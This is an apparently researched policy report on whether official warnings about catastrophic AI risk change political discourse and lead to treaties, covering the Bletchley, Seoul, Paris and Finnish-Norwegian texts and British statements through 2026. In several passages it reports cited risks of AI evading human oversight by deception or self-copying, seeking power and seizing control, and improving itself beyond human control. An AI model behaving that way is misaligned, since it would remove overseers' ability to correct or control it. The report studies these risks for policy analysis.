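# Official warnings about AI catastrophe: do they change what is politically sayable, and do they lead to binding international rules?

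## What counts as an official warning, and what the Overton window is

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes mass death, escapes human control or brings about human extinction. For a long time, mainly researchers, writers and a few technology executives talked about it, but since 2023 governments have too. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

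Some people who want binding rules on AI, meaning statutes or treaties with legal force, have high hopes for official warnings. They often explain this hope in terms of the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can back at a given time without being treated as extreme. They argue that once a head of government has said that AI could escape control, other politicians can safely say so too, and can then propose measures to match. They may be right, but Joseph Overton had a different idea in mind, and his colleagues have for years said something close to the opposite.

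### Overton's window

Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. In the mid-1990s he had trouble raising money. His colleague Joseph Lehman, later the centre's president, explained why in On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*. People give money to lawmakers they like, but a think tank has no vote in the legislature, so donors found it hard to see what they were paying for. Overton's answer was a picture he called "the window of political possibility". After he died in a plane crash in 2003, his colleagues named it the Overton window.

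In the centre's earliest essay on the idea for general readers, Russell (2006) described an upright yardstick with the most extreme policies on an issue at the two ends and every gradation in between. Overton ordered the policies by how much the government intervenes, from "less free" at the bottom to "more free" at the top. He made the scale vertical so that nobody would confuse it with left and right (Lehman, 2009). The window is the group of neighbouring policies that are politically acceptable at a given time. Politicians who choose policies within it can expect to survive the next election, but they take a serious risk if they go outside it. The window can move up or down the scale, and it can widen or narrow.

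Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling, but could not seriously propose charter schools, which receive public money and run themselves. As parents learned of such schemes elsewhere, the top of the window rose to include charter schools. A shift can also close off options. Russell added that the bottom of the window rose too, and restrictions on home schooling that had once been ordinary policy became dangerous to propose.

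The scale that most people now associate with the window came from Joshua Treviño, a Republican commentator at another free-market think tank, rather than from Overton. In 2006 Treviño wrote that an idea passes through roughly six stages on its way to legitimacy: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. A post on the left-wing site Daily Kos reproduced his text at length to show Democrats how their opponents operated. Overton's scale ranks many policies at one moment by how much government they involve, while Treviño's tracks how well people receive a single policy over time. Same-sex marriage in the United States moved along Treviño's scale. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* puts it on the border of radical and unthinkable in 1991 and at acceptable or even sensible by 2003, after writers such as Andrew Sullivan had argued for it for years. It later became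 popular, and then law.

Both scales rank policies, but "AI could escape human control" is a claim about the world. A politician may be free to make that claim long before anyone is free to propose a policy to address it.

### Who moves the window

The Mackinac Center has consistently held that politicians are "more followers than they are leaders". When the broadcaster Glenn Beck told his viewers in 2009 that politicians move the window, Lehman replied that this was "a rare and special case". Ordinarily, he wrote, social change comes first, political change follows, and policy comes last. He told On the Media that lawmakers mostly ratify what the public has already decided, and compared their work to the last five yards of a football field.

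The centre's favourite examples fit this order. One is the campaign against drunk driving, which the Mackinac Center (2025) traces to Candace Lightner, who founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after her daughter's death. She and her allies lobbied for decades, and all fifty states now have tough penalties. Prohibition is the cautionary example, because a social movement won the policy but was too weak to keep it. An account in The Daily Wire also describes lawmakers as enacting what the public has already chosen, but it adds that crises can move the window. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments closed businesses and restricted travel within weeks, and the public accepted measures that it would not have tolerated a month earlier.

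In a popular rival version, activists move the window on purpose by proposing something outrageous, so that a slightly less outrageous proposal looks moderate. Beck based a best-selling 2010 thriller on this version, and an essay in The New Republic blames the novel for the lasting impression that a moving window means somebody has tampered with the consensus. Lehman calls this version a misunderstanding. Even Sean McElwee, an activist who used the technique on the American left, told On the Media that it fails without people in the streets supporting it. The disagreement matters less for this report because neither side gives governments the main role in moving the window.

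The original model of the Overton window deserves little authority. A think tank devised it for its donors, and it is convenient for a think tank to believe that think tanks shape opinion while legislators ratify it. When the interviewer suggested that the idea had begun as a kind of public relations, Lehman agreed. The supporting cases are anecdotes, and nobody at the centre proposed a way to measure where the window's edges lie. Lehman allowed that a politician who steps outside the window may be a true leader who can shift it alone, or may be heading for a very hard re-election campaign, but he gave no way to tell the two apart in advance. Russell's wording is even looser, because a change of opinion among "politicians and the people in general" is enough to shift the window.

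So Overton's colleagues have not shown that governments cannot move the window. But anyone who says that a prime minister's warning will make new policies possible is claiming an exception to Overton's model, and needs to give reasons for it.

The early history of the AI debate appears to fit the ordinary case. *The Overton Window widens*, a forum post from the spring of 2023, collected evidence that people could now talk about AI and extinction without seeming strange. It listed articles in the *New York Times* and other large outlets, remarks by Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, statements by the heads of AI companies, and a poll in which 55% of Americans said AI could eventually pose an existential threat. The list contains no statement by a government. When Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, took up the subject that October, he came close to ratifying an existing view,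 because he quoted a statement that hundreds of AI experts had already signed.

But AI differs from Michigan's schools in two ways. First, parents can judge a school for themselves, but almost no voter can test a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models currently available). The British government can, and it founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 partly to do so. A warning from AISI might therefore tell voters something they could not have found out themselves. Second, a head of government speaks to other governments as well as to voters. Overton's model, which is built around state legislators who want to keep their seats, does not account for that audience. Whether either difference is large enough to matter is an empirical question.

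### Kinds of official warning

An official acknowledgement is a statement by a government, or by a sitting minister or head of government, that AI could cause catastrophe. These statements vary greatly in weight. One can rank them, along with weaker and stronger documents, by how much authority is behind them and how hard they would be to retract.

A commissioned report is a weak candidate for an official warning. In November 2022 the US State Department gave a $250,000 contract to Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI. The report appeared in March 2024, and TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* summarized it. Gladstone wrote that advanced AI could in the worst case threaten the human species with extinction. It urged Congress to make it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and suggested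 that publishing the inner workings of powerful models might carry jail time. The first page states that the recommendations "do not reflect the views" of the department or the government. Because the government paid for the warning but did not issue it, the report falls just short of an official acknowledgement.

The next step up is a minister's remark, such as a technology secretary telling a radio interviewer that AI might one day escape human control. The speaker holds office, but colleagues can disown the remark the same day.

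A head of government's speech is harder to disown. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, began by calling himself unashamedly optimistic about technology. He then said, as The Herald reported, that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He also announced the institute that became AISI, which was to examine and test new models but had no power to forbid them.

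A joint declaration is a single text that several governments endorse. The following week, at the summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories, which included the United States and China, took on no enforceable duty.

Voluntary commitments with specific duties go further, because outsiders can check whether the signatories keep them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made legally unenforceable promises to the British and South Korean governments. They said they would publish safety frameworks and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

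A statute, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, can be enforced. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble mentions problems of control among them. A treaty binds states to one another, but none exists on catastrophic AI risk. The closest is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

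Official weight and alarming content do not rise together along this scale. Gladstone's authors proposed far more than Sunak did, with far less behind them. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told TIME that the American government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban on large training runs. Existing policy used thresholds of computing power to trigger extra transparency and other requirements, never to make training illegal, and he expected no change without "some kind of exogenous shock". In Overton's terms, Allen was saying that the ban lay outside the window and that a report would not move it. (A shock may also open what political scientists call a policy window, a short period in which a prepared proposal can become law, which is a different idea despite the name.)

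Statutes and treaties also need to be treated separately from warnings, because they are the binding rules that warnings may or may not lead to. Counting the AI Act both as an official warning and as evidence that warnings lead to rules would be circular. The possible causes of such rules are remarks, speeches and declarations. Voluntary commitments fall in between, because a warning might lead to them and they might then lead to a law.

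### From a statement to a rule

The hopeful view of official warnings depends on a chain with four links:

1. A government's statement changes what politicians at home can say and propose.
2. Other governments follow with statements of their own.
3. Governments open negotiations.
4. The negotiations end in a binding rule.

Each link can hold even if the next one fails. A parliament may debate superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work) at length while all other governments ignore it, and negotiators may meet for a decade without agreeing on anything. If each link had an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in sixteen. The order can also vary, since a government might persuade its neighbours before it persuades its own backbenchers.

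A more basic difficulty is that all four things can happen in the right order without the first causing the last. Suppose the prime minister of an island state warns in March that overcrowded ferries will drown hundreds of people. Other leaders in the region say the same over the summer, talks begin, and in November twelve countries sign a ferry-safety convention. Her speech caused the convention only if, had she kept quiet, the twelve countries would have signed nothing, signed later, or signed something weaker. The order of events doesn't show this, and at least three other explanations fit the same dates.

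A warning and the negotiations that follow it may have a common cause. Suppose a ferry sank in February, and the sinking prompted both the prime minister's speech and the negotiations among the twelve governments. The governments would then have negotiated even without the speech. Real warnings often follow events that could prompt action themselves. Burnham's came days after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He said there was evidence that AI had assisted in the attack.

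Another is that the drafting was already under way. Officials from the twelve countries had worked on the text for two years and had scheduled the signing for November long before anyone gave a speech. The same doubt applies to the AI Act, because the European Commission first proposed it in April 2021.

The remaining possibility is that the government spoke because it had already decided to act. In this account, the cabinet agreed in January to back a convention, and the prime minister gave her speech to prepare voters. This is the hardest of the three to judge, because the speech may still have helped bring about the convention. If voters would have punished her for signing without explanation, the convention needed the speech, even though the speech didn't prompt it.

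Each story needs different evidence. For the sinking, the test is whether countries whose people saw the same news but whose leaders said nothing joined the negotiations just as readily. For the drafting, one would compare versions of the text from before and after March. For the prior decision, one would need the cabinet papers, which governments tend to keep closed for decades, so outsiders won't be able to read the ones on AI soon. Leaders also give so many speeches that a historian who works backwards from any treaty will nearly always find one that seems to predict it. The count therefore has to include warnings that were not followed by rules and rules that arrived without a warning.

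## What governments have said about catastrophic AI risk since 2023

Official language about catastrophic AI risk became alarming over a few months of 2023. Such language faded from joint statements in 2025 and returned in the second half of 2026. Britain and the United States, which led the first round in 2023, have not signed the joint texts of 2026.

### The first warnings, 2023 and 2024

The earliest official warnings drew on a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. That July António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and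 existential risks". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, quotes the speech on its website. Guterres does not speak for any government, so his speech isn't an official acknowledgement, but the politicians who came next also attributed the alarm to the people who build and study the technology.

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used her annual address to the European Parliament to read aloud the sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. She presented it as the view of leading developers, academics and experts, and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the same speech, she promised European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers to train their models.

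Rishi Sunak quoted the sentence too, six weeks later, and added that humanity could lose control of AI completely. But he said people did not need to lose sleep over this risk now, because some experts thought it would never happen. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate.

The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 went further in one respect, because the governments warned of catastrophic harm in their own name. They said it could come from deliberate misuse or from a failure to keep AI in line with what people want, but did not claim to know how likely either was. According to the Canadian news site The Logic, Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said at the opening of the summit that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would play out, though she also told the delegates that they had "the mandate to uphold humanity's safety and security".

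Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said in London the same day that AI-designed bioweapons could endanger millions of lives, and that people called such threats existential because they could endanger humanity itself. She then argued that harms already happening, such as a faulty algorithm that cuts off a patient's health care, also deserved the word "existential". Her speech officially acknowledged catastrophic risks while trying to turn the conversation towards present harms.

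China signed the Bletchley Declaration and also described the danger in its own terms. At the Security Council meeting where Guterres spoke, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that governments must stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". In October 2023 China issued a Global AI Governance Initiative and demanded in it that developers keep AI under human control at all times. The most explicit Chinese wording is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national committee on cybersecurity standards published in September 2024. It lists a risk that AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. This is more vivid than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but it was one item in a long list of risks, and a standards committee has much less authority than a head of government.

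Gladstone AI's report of March 2024 was the most alarming American document of the period, but it had no government authority. It warned of extinction and said that advanced AI could destabilise global security in ways "reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons" (quoted in TIME).

In Seoul that May, ministers described the danger more precisely than leaders had at Bletchley. Twenty-seven countries, including the United States and Britain, and the EU recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China, one of the two countries that mattered most, took part in the summit but did not sign, though it had signed the Bletchley declaration six months earlier.

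Many scientists thought governments were still doing far too little. As the summit opened, twenty-five of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, published a paper in *Science* asking governments to require risk assessments with enforceable consequences, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). They noted that the American AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the US Food and Drug Administration.

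### The retreat of 2025

France held the third summit, called the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. Bletchley's title had included the word "safety". Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, endorsed the closing statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025). The statement had many more signatories than Bletchley's, but its text was much weaker. It dealt mainly with open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI and contained no warning of catastrophe.

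The United States and Britain both declined to sign the statement, for different reasons. JD Vance, the American vice president, used his speech to attack "hand-wringing about safety". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reported him as saying that restrictions on AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The British government cited "national interest", according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. A spokesperson also complained that the statement did not do enough to address the harder questions about national security. Taken at their word, the Americans declined because the text pointed towards regulation, and the British partly because it did not go far enough.

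France, the host, took a mixed position. President Emmanuel Macron answered Vance by calling for "rules" and a "framework of trust", but he also announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The EU unveiled a €200 billion AI plan. Von der Leyen's Commission had warned of extinction seventeen months earlier, but its main concern was now catching up in AI.

The clearest textual evidence of the retreat comes from the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. In 2023 its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers that included tests for biological threats and for "self-replicating" models. In June 2025, at their summit in Alberta, the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus found that the word "safety" appears in it "exactly zero times". The leaders worried about the strain on power grids and about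 people and firms missing out on the technology, but did not mention biological threats or deepfake fraud.

Counting one word is a crude test, and a statement about prosperity would naturally focus on prosperity, but Kraus showed the same change elsewhere. After the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies pledged to limit the technology's risks to elections. The pledge expired that December, and nobody tried to replace it at the 2025 conference. NATO's 2024 strategy had a section on the misuse of AI. In 2025, NATO published a plan to adopt new technologies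 within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some procedural risk as part of moving quickly.

Kraus attributed a large share of this to the Trump administration. The Biden White House had sponsored much of the earlier diplomacy, and one of its advisers said that the G7 code drew heavily on promises American companies had made to the White House. Some Republicans had also come to see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing policy on speech and race. The G7 issues joint statements by agreement, so one reluctant member can remove a subject from them even if the other six have not changed their minds.

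Trump doesn't fully explain the shift, because France had changed its position a year before he won the 2024 election. In late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, though eighteen months earlier it had itself proposed that the Act cover such models. In between, ChatGPT had appeared, and investors had put €105 million into Mistral, a new French AI company. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former minister in Macron's government, warned that the Act could kill the company. France also began planning its summit on AI's opportunities well before the US election.

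Leaders retreated mainly in their joint statements. British officials continued to support the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks, and Britain held its first dialogue on AI with China. Several safety institutes, some under new names, continued to test models together for dangerous capabilities. No government that had signed at Bletchley formally withdrew its signature, but the signatories stopped repeating the warning. This matters if other politicians rely on such warnings to judge what they can safely say.

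India co-chaired the Paris summit, then hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had stressed a different concern, that the countries of the global South should not fall behind.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call of September 2026

In Britain, Parliament took up the subject again before the government did. The House of Lords held debates on the risks of advanced AI in January 2026. Most peers are not ministers, so their speeches were evidence of what a British politician could say rather than of what the government thought.

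The next joint text came from Finland and Norway, neither of which had been among the 28 countries at Bletchley. On 21 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders who signed it wrote that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", and that scientists and executives were warning that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". They said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

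This wording is milder than that of 2023, and the text does not use the words "catastrophe", "extinction" or "existential". The accompanying Finnish-language announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), is blunter. It cites Guterres's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks now facing humanity, along with climate change and inequality. Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. Støre wanted AI to develop no faster than people could keep control of it.

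But the leaders asked for much more than the Bletchley signatories had. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states once a model crosses a certain level of capability. These requests are not binding. As the Hindustan Times noted, the leaders did not specify the levels of capability that would trigger a meeting, and governments would have to negotiate them.

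According to the Finnish announcement, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed at launch, and the list of names confirms this. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other nineteen signatories each represent one country: Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Australia. Press reports gave different numbers, and some included France, which is not on the list. Reports of 22 countries probably came from counting each leader as a separate country.

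The United States, China and Britain are not among the signatories. None of the four countries that had hosted the AI summits (Britain, South Korea, France and India) had signed on the day of the launch. The signatories are largely middle powers, states with diplomatic weight that do not lead the AI race. About half of them had signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own right. The text stayed open for others to join.

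The next day, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported pressure on Andy Burnham's government in Britain to sign. That month Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had written to the prime minister, to Guterres and to the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asking for a "new multi-national treaty for the regulated and safe development of superintelligence". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* carried his letter and the Cabinet Office's reply. In the reply, a spokesperson said that Britain had the best-funded AI security institute in the world, a claim that did not address Jones's request for a treaty.

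### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron tried again on 9 November with a meeting of about fifty people, held in Paris and by video. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, which drew on a statement from the French presidency, they included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The American treasury secretary, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also took part. Afterwards Macron wrote, in a post that NDTV translated, that AI's rapid progress brings "real risks" for collective security and that everyone present shared this diagnosis.

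The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which opens with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Its strongest language on danger is a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong, to prevent "cascading systemic risks", a passage quoted in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories agreed to evaluate advanced models for loss of human control and for misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. This made loss of control, which leaders at Bletchley had acknowledged as a possibility, a routine item for testers to check. The signatories also promised early warnings of serious incidents and a public collection of non-sensitive test results. Developers agreed to let qualified outsiders test their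 models, and governments agreed to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Six governments signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), a Turkish report based on an announcement by the Canadian prime minister's office, lists these six, as does BetaKit. Four non-governmental organisations also signed, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* adds Japan to the governments, but this looks like a mistake. It may have arisen because Japan took part in the meeting and the Tokyo company Sakana AI signed.

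Britain did not sign at the launch either. Downing Street's note, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), records that Burnham joined the call and thanked Macron for his work. Burnham spoke about AI's promise in treating cancer and dementia, said governments should stay clear-eyed about the risks, and offered AISI's expertise. The note doesn't mention a signature, and Britain is not on the Canadian list. Five of the eight visiting leaders who took part signed. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone did not.

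The French presidency claimed that the Paris Call was the first text to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim is somewhat overstated, since sixteen companies had already made safety promises to two governments at Seoul. The Paris Call was new in that governments and companies signed the same document. Google and Meta, which had both made the Seoul commitments, did not sign it, and neither did the United States or China.

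Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, the group that had reproduced Guterres's warning, complained that the Call lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to anything in the text, but that voluntary standards had failed before and no regulator would follow these up.

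### Britain's warning

Three weeks after that call, Burnham gave the starkest warning by a British prime minister since Sunak's. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was approaching a point at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). He called this a tipping point beyond which the technology could do significant harm, according to an Associated Press report that WSOC-TV published.

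Burnham's evidence was a letter from AISI, which he read from and asked the institute to publish. AISI's officials wrote that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, "with potentially significant consequences for harm". They added that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement had therefore "come a lot closer in recent months". They were less tentative about current safety techniques, which they said have "significant limitations" and for which "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted by The Straits Times.

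This is more restrained than the sentence that von der Leyen and Sunak had quoted. The officials' central judgement is about control, and they call the harm that might follow only "potentially significant". The letter is important because of who wrote it. In 2023 leaders had to rely on warnings from company heads and academics, and a sceptic could reply that the companies were advertising their own power. By 2026 a prime minister could cite a public body that tests the models itself. AISI's independence has limits, though, because it must learn largely from the companies how far they use AI to build AI. Burnham had also telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, two days before he spoke.

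He said the picture was not "all doom" and that he didn't wish to be alarmist, much as Sunak had in 2023. But he also set out a plan. Britain would chair the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027 and use the year to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI for leaders to agree at their summit that November. He admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries. A new cabinet committee under Burnham would oversee AI at home.

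The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should have confidence that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

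The first three are close to what Stubb and Støre had proposed ten weeks earlier. Downing Street left out two of the September demands: mandatory testing before release and a new international institution for verification. Burnham described the danger in more alarming terms than Stubb and Støre had, but his published proposals were weaker.

Two days later, on 2 December, a British minister came closer to the language of 2023. Times Radio asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether he agreed with an expert who said the possibility of human extinction kept her awake at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he answered. He immediately added that he was also worried that Britain had failed to build the last wave of technology and now depended on companies elsewhere, and concluded that safety in the long run meant building AI in Britain. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk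 of human extinction* reported cautiously that he had "suggested" he was worried about extinction. That caution seems right, because the interviewer had introduced the word and Narayan turned his answer into an argument for industrial policy.

By the end of 2026, Britain had therefore issued some of the strongest official warnings of any government but had signed neither of the autumn's joint texts. Its reasons are not clear. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to lead on regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham may also have preferred a text that Britain would draft at talks it hosted, with the United States and China taking part, to one that mostly smaller states had already written. Both explanations could be true, and in either case a government's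 public alarm is a poor guide to whether it will sign a text that others have written.

### The United States

American officials changed their language more than officials from any other large signatory of the Bletchley Declaration. Kamala Harris had spoken of threats to the existence of humanity. In September 2026, while break-ins by AI agents were still in the news, Donald Trump posted that the only control or guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the United States had one.

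In his post, Trump rejected rules but did not deny that AI could be dangerous. His administration has adopted some of the vocabulary of people who fear the technology. The American counterpart of AISI, already renamed once in 2025, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WSOC-TV reported that its budget was about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. Scientists writing in *Science* in 2024 had complained about the same figure, when Biden was president and the center had a different name.

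### The statements in order

Speeches and remarks have no signatories, so the last two columns apply mainly to joint texts. The table lists absentees as of the launch.

| Date | Speaker or text | Strongest wording on the danger | Signatories or status | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | Read out the experts' statement on "the risk of extinction from AI" | Speech | – |
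| 26 October 2023 | Rishi Sunak, Britain | "humanity could lose control of AI completely" | Speech | – |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China, Britain and France | Norway; Finland (except through the EU) |
| March 2024 | Gladstone AI's report | "extinction-level threat to the human species" | The US State Department paid for it but did not endorse it | – |
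| 22 May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Severe risks from models able to "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and Britain | China |
| September 2024 | China's AI Safety Governance Framework | AI might try to seize control from humans | Standards committee | – |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | No warning of catastrophe | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China and India | US, Britain |
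| February 2025 | JD Vance, United States | Dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" | Speech | – |
| June 2025 | G7 Statement on AI for Prosperity | None; the word "safety" does not appear | G7 leaders | – |
| September 2026 | Donald Trump, United States | None; AI needs only a "strong and smart" president | Social media post | – |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, Britain, France, India, South Korea |
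| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | "cascading systemic risks"; tests for loss of control | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway; ten companies; four NGOs | US, China, Britain, Japan; Google, Meta |
| 30 November 2026 | Andy Burnham, Britain, citing AISI | Capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" | Evidence to MPs | – |
| 2 December 2026 | Kanishka Narayan, Britain | "I'm incredibly worried about it", when asked about extinction | Radio interview | – |

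## The case that official acknowledgement opens the way to a treaty

People who expect official warnings to lead to a treaty think that warnings come early in the sequence and binding commitments come last. Britain's absence from the autumn's joint texts is therefore compatible with their view.

### From informed lawmakers to a treaty

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, gives the most detailed version of the sequence in its strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*. Under the plan, campaigners write policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform everyone who matters in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and get each of them to take a position on those policies. ControlAI calls the plan "simple, obvious even", and considers it a massive civic failure that nobody had genuinely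 tried it.

ControlAI's staff report that most politicians they meet have never been told plainly that leading AI scientists and company heads fear human extinction. The plan's originator has argued that persuading lawmakers is the easiest part of the work, because they already care about staying alive, and that it is harder to get their attention, inform them and find something useful for each of them to do. The originator also thinks the Overton window has served as an excuse. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that extinction and binding regulation were far outside the window, but British parliamentarians signed its statement on both.

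This diagnosis fits poorly with the usual argument for official warnings, which is that politicians keep quiet because they fear ridicule, so a prime minister who speaks up frees them to follow. If they keep quiet because nobody has told them about the risk, the speech is useful mainly as news, and a half-hour private briefing would inform them just as well. Uninformed politicians should come round after such a briefing without waiting, as frightened ones would, for somebody prominent to go first. ControlAI's recruits are some evidence that ignorance is the larger obstacle, although adding one's name to a campaign group's statement is a small act that may not require much courage.

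ControlAI also has a reason to inform voters and journalists as well as ministers. The executive branch negotiates treaties, but ControlAI thinks it rarely takes a bold position without pressure from parliament, the press, the public and the people ministers talk to, a view Joseph Overton's colleagues would mostly share. On this view, a head of government's warning of catastrophe is partly a product of earlier campaigning, as well as a possible cause of what comes next.

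After the briefings come national laws. ControlAI has drafted bills for Britain and the United States, and its proposals include:

- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence
- a ban on dangerous capabilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking
- a duty on companies to show, before they run an AI system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities
- licences for developing advanced AI.

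Countries that have passed such laws would then press others to join a treaty. ControlAI expects each national commitment to make a global restriction more likely.

ControlAI wants a government to start by saying what the danger is. In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, published in The Spectator Australia on 3 May 2026, it criticised Britain's response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system without human direction. AISI had published a blog post, and the technology secretary had told businesses to improve their cybersecurity. ControlAI wanted ministers to treat superintelligence as a security risk of the highest order, and wrote that this "starts with the government saying so, openly". It said Britain should then prevent the development of superintelligence at home and build a coalition to prohibit it everywhere.

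The article presents Winston Churchill as a model of foresight. In a 1924 essay he warned that science was about to produce weapons that the League of Nations could not protect the world from, and in a 1931 essay he described the energy that nuclear fusion might release. He is an odd choice for this argument because he held no government office when he wrote either essay, so neither was an official warning, and no agreement on atomic weapons followed before Hiroshima. The example shows that a politician can be right about a danger years in advance without changing what governments do.

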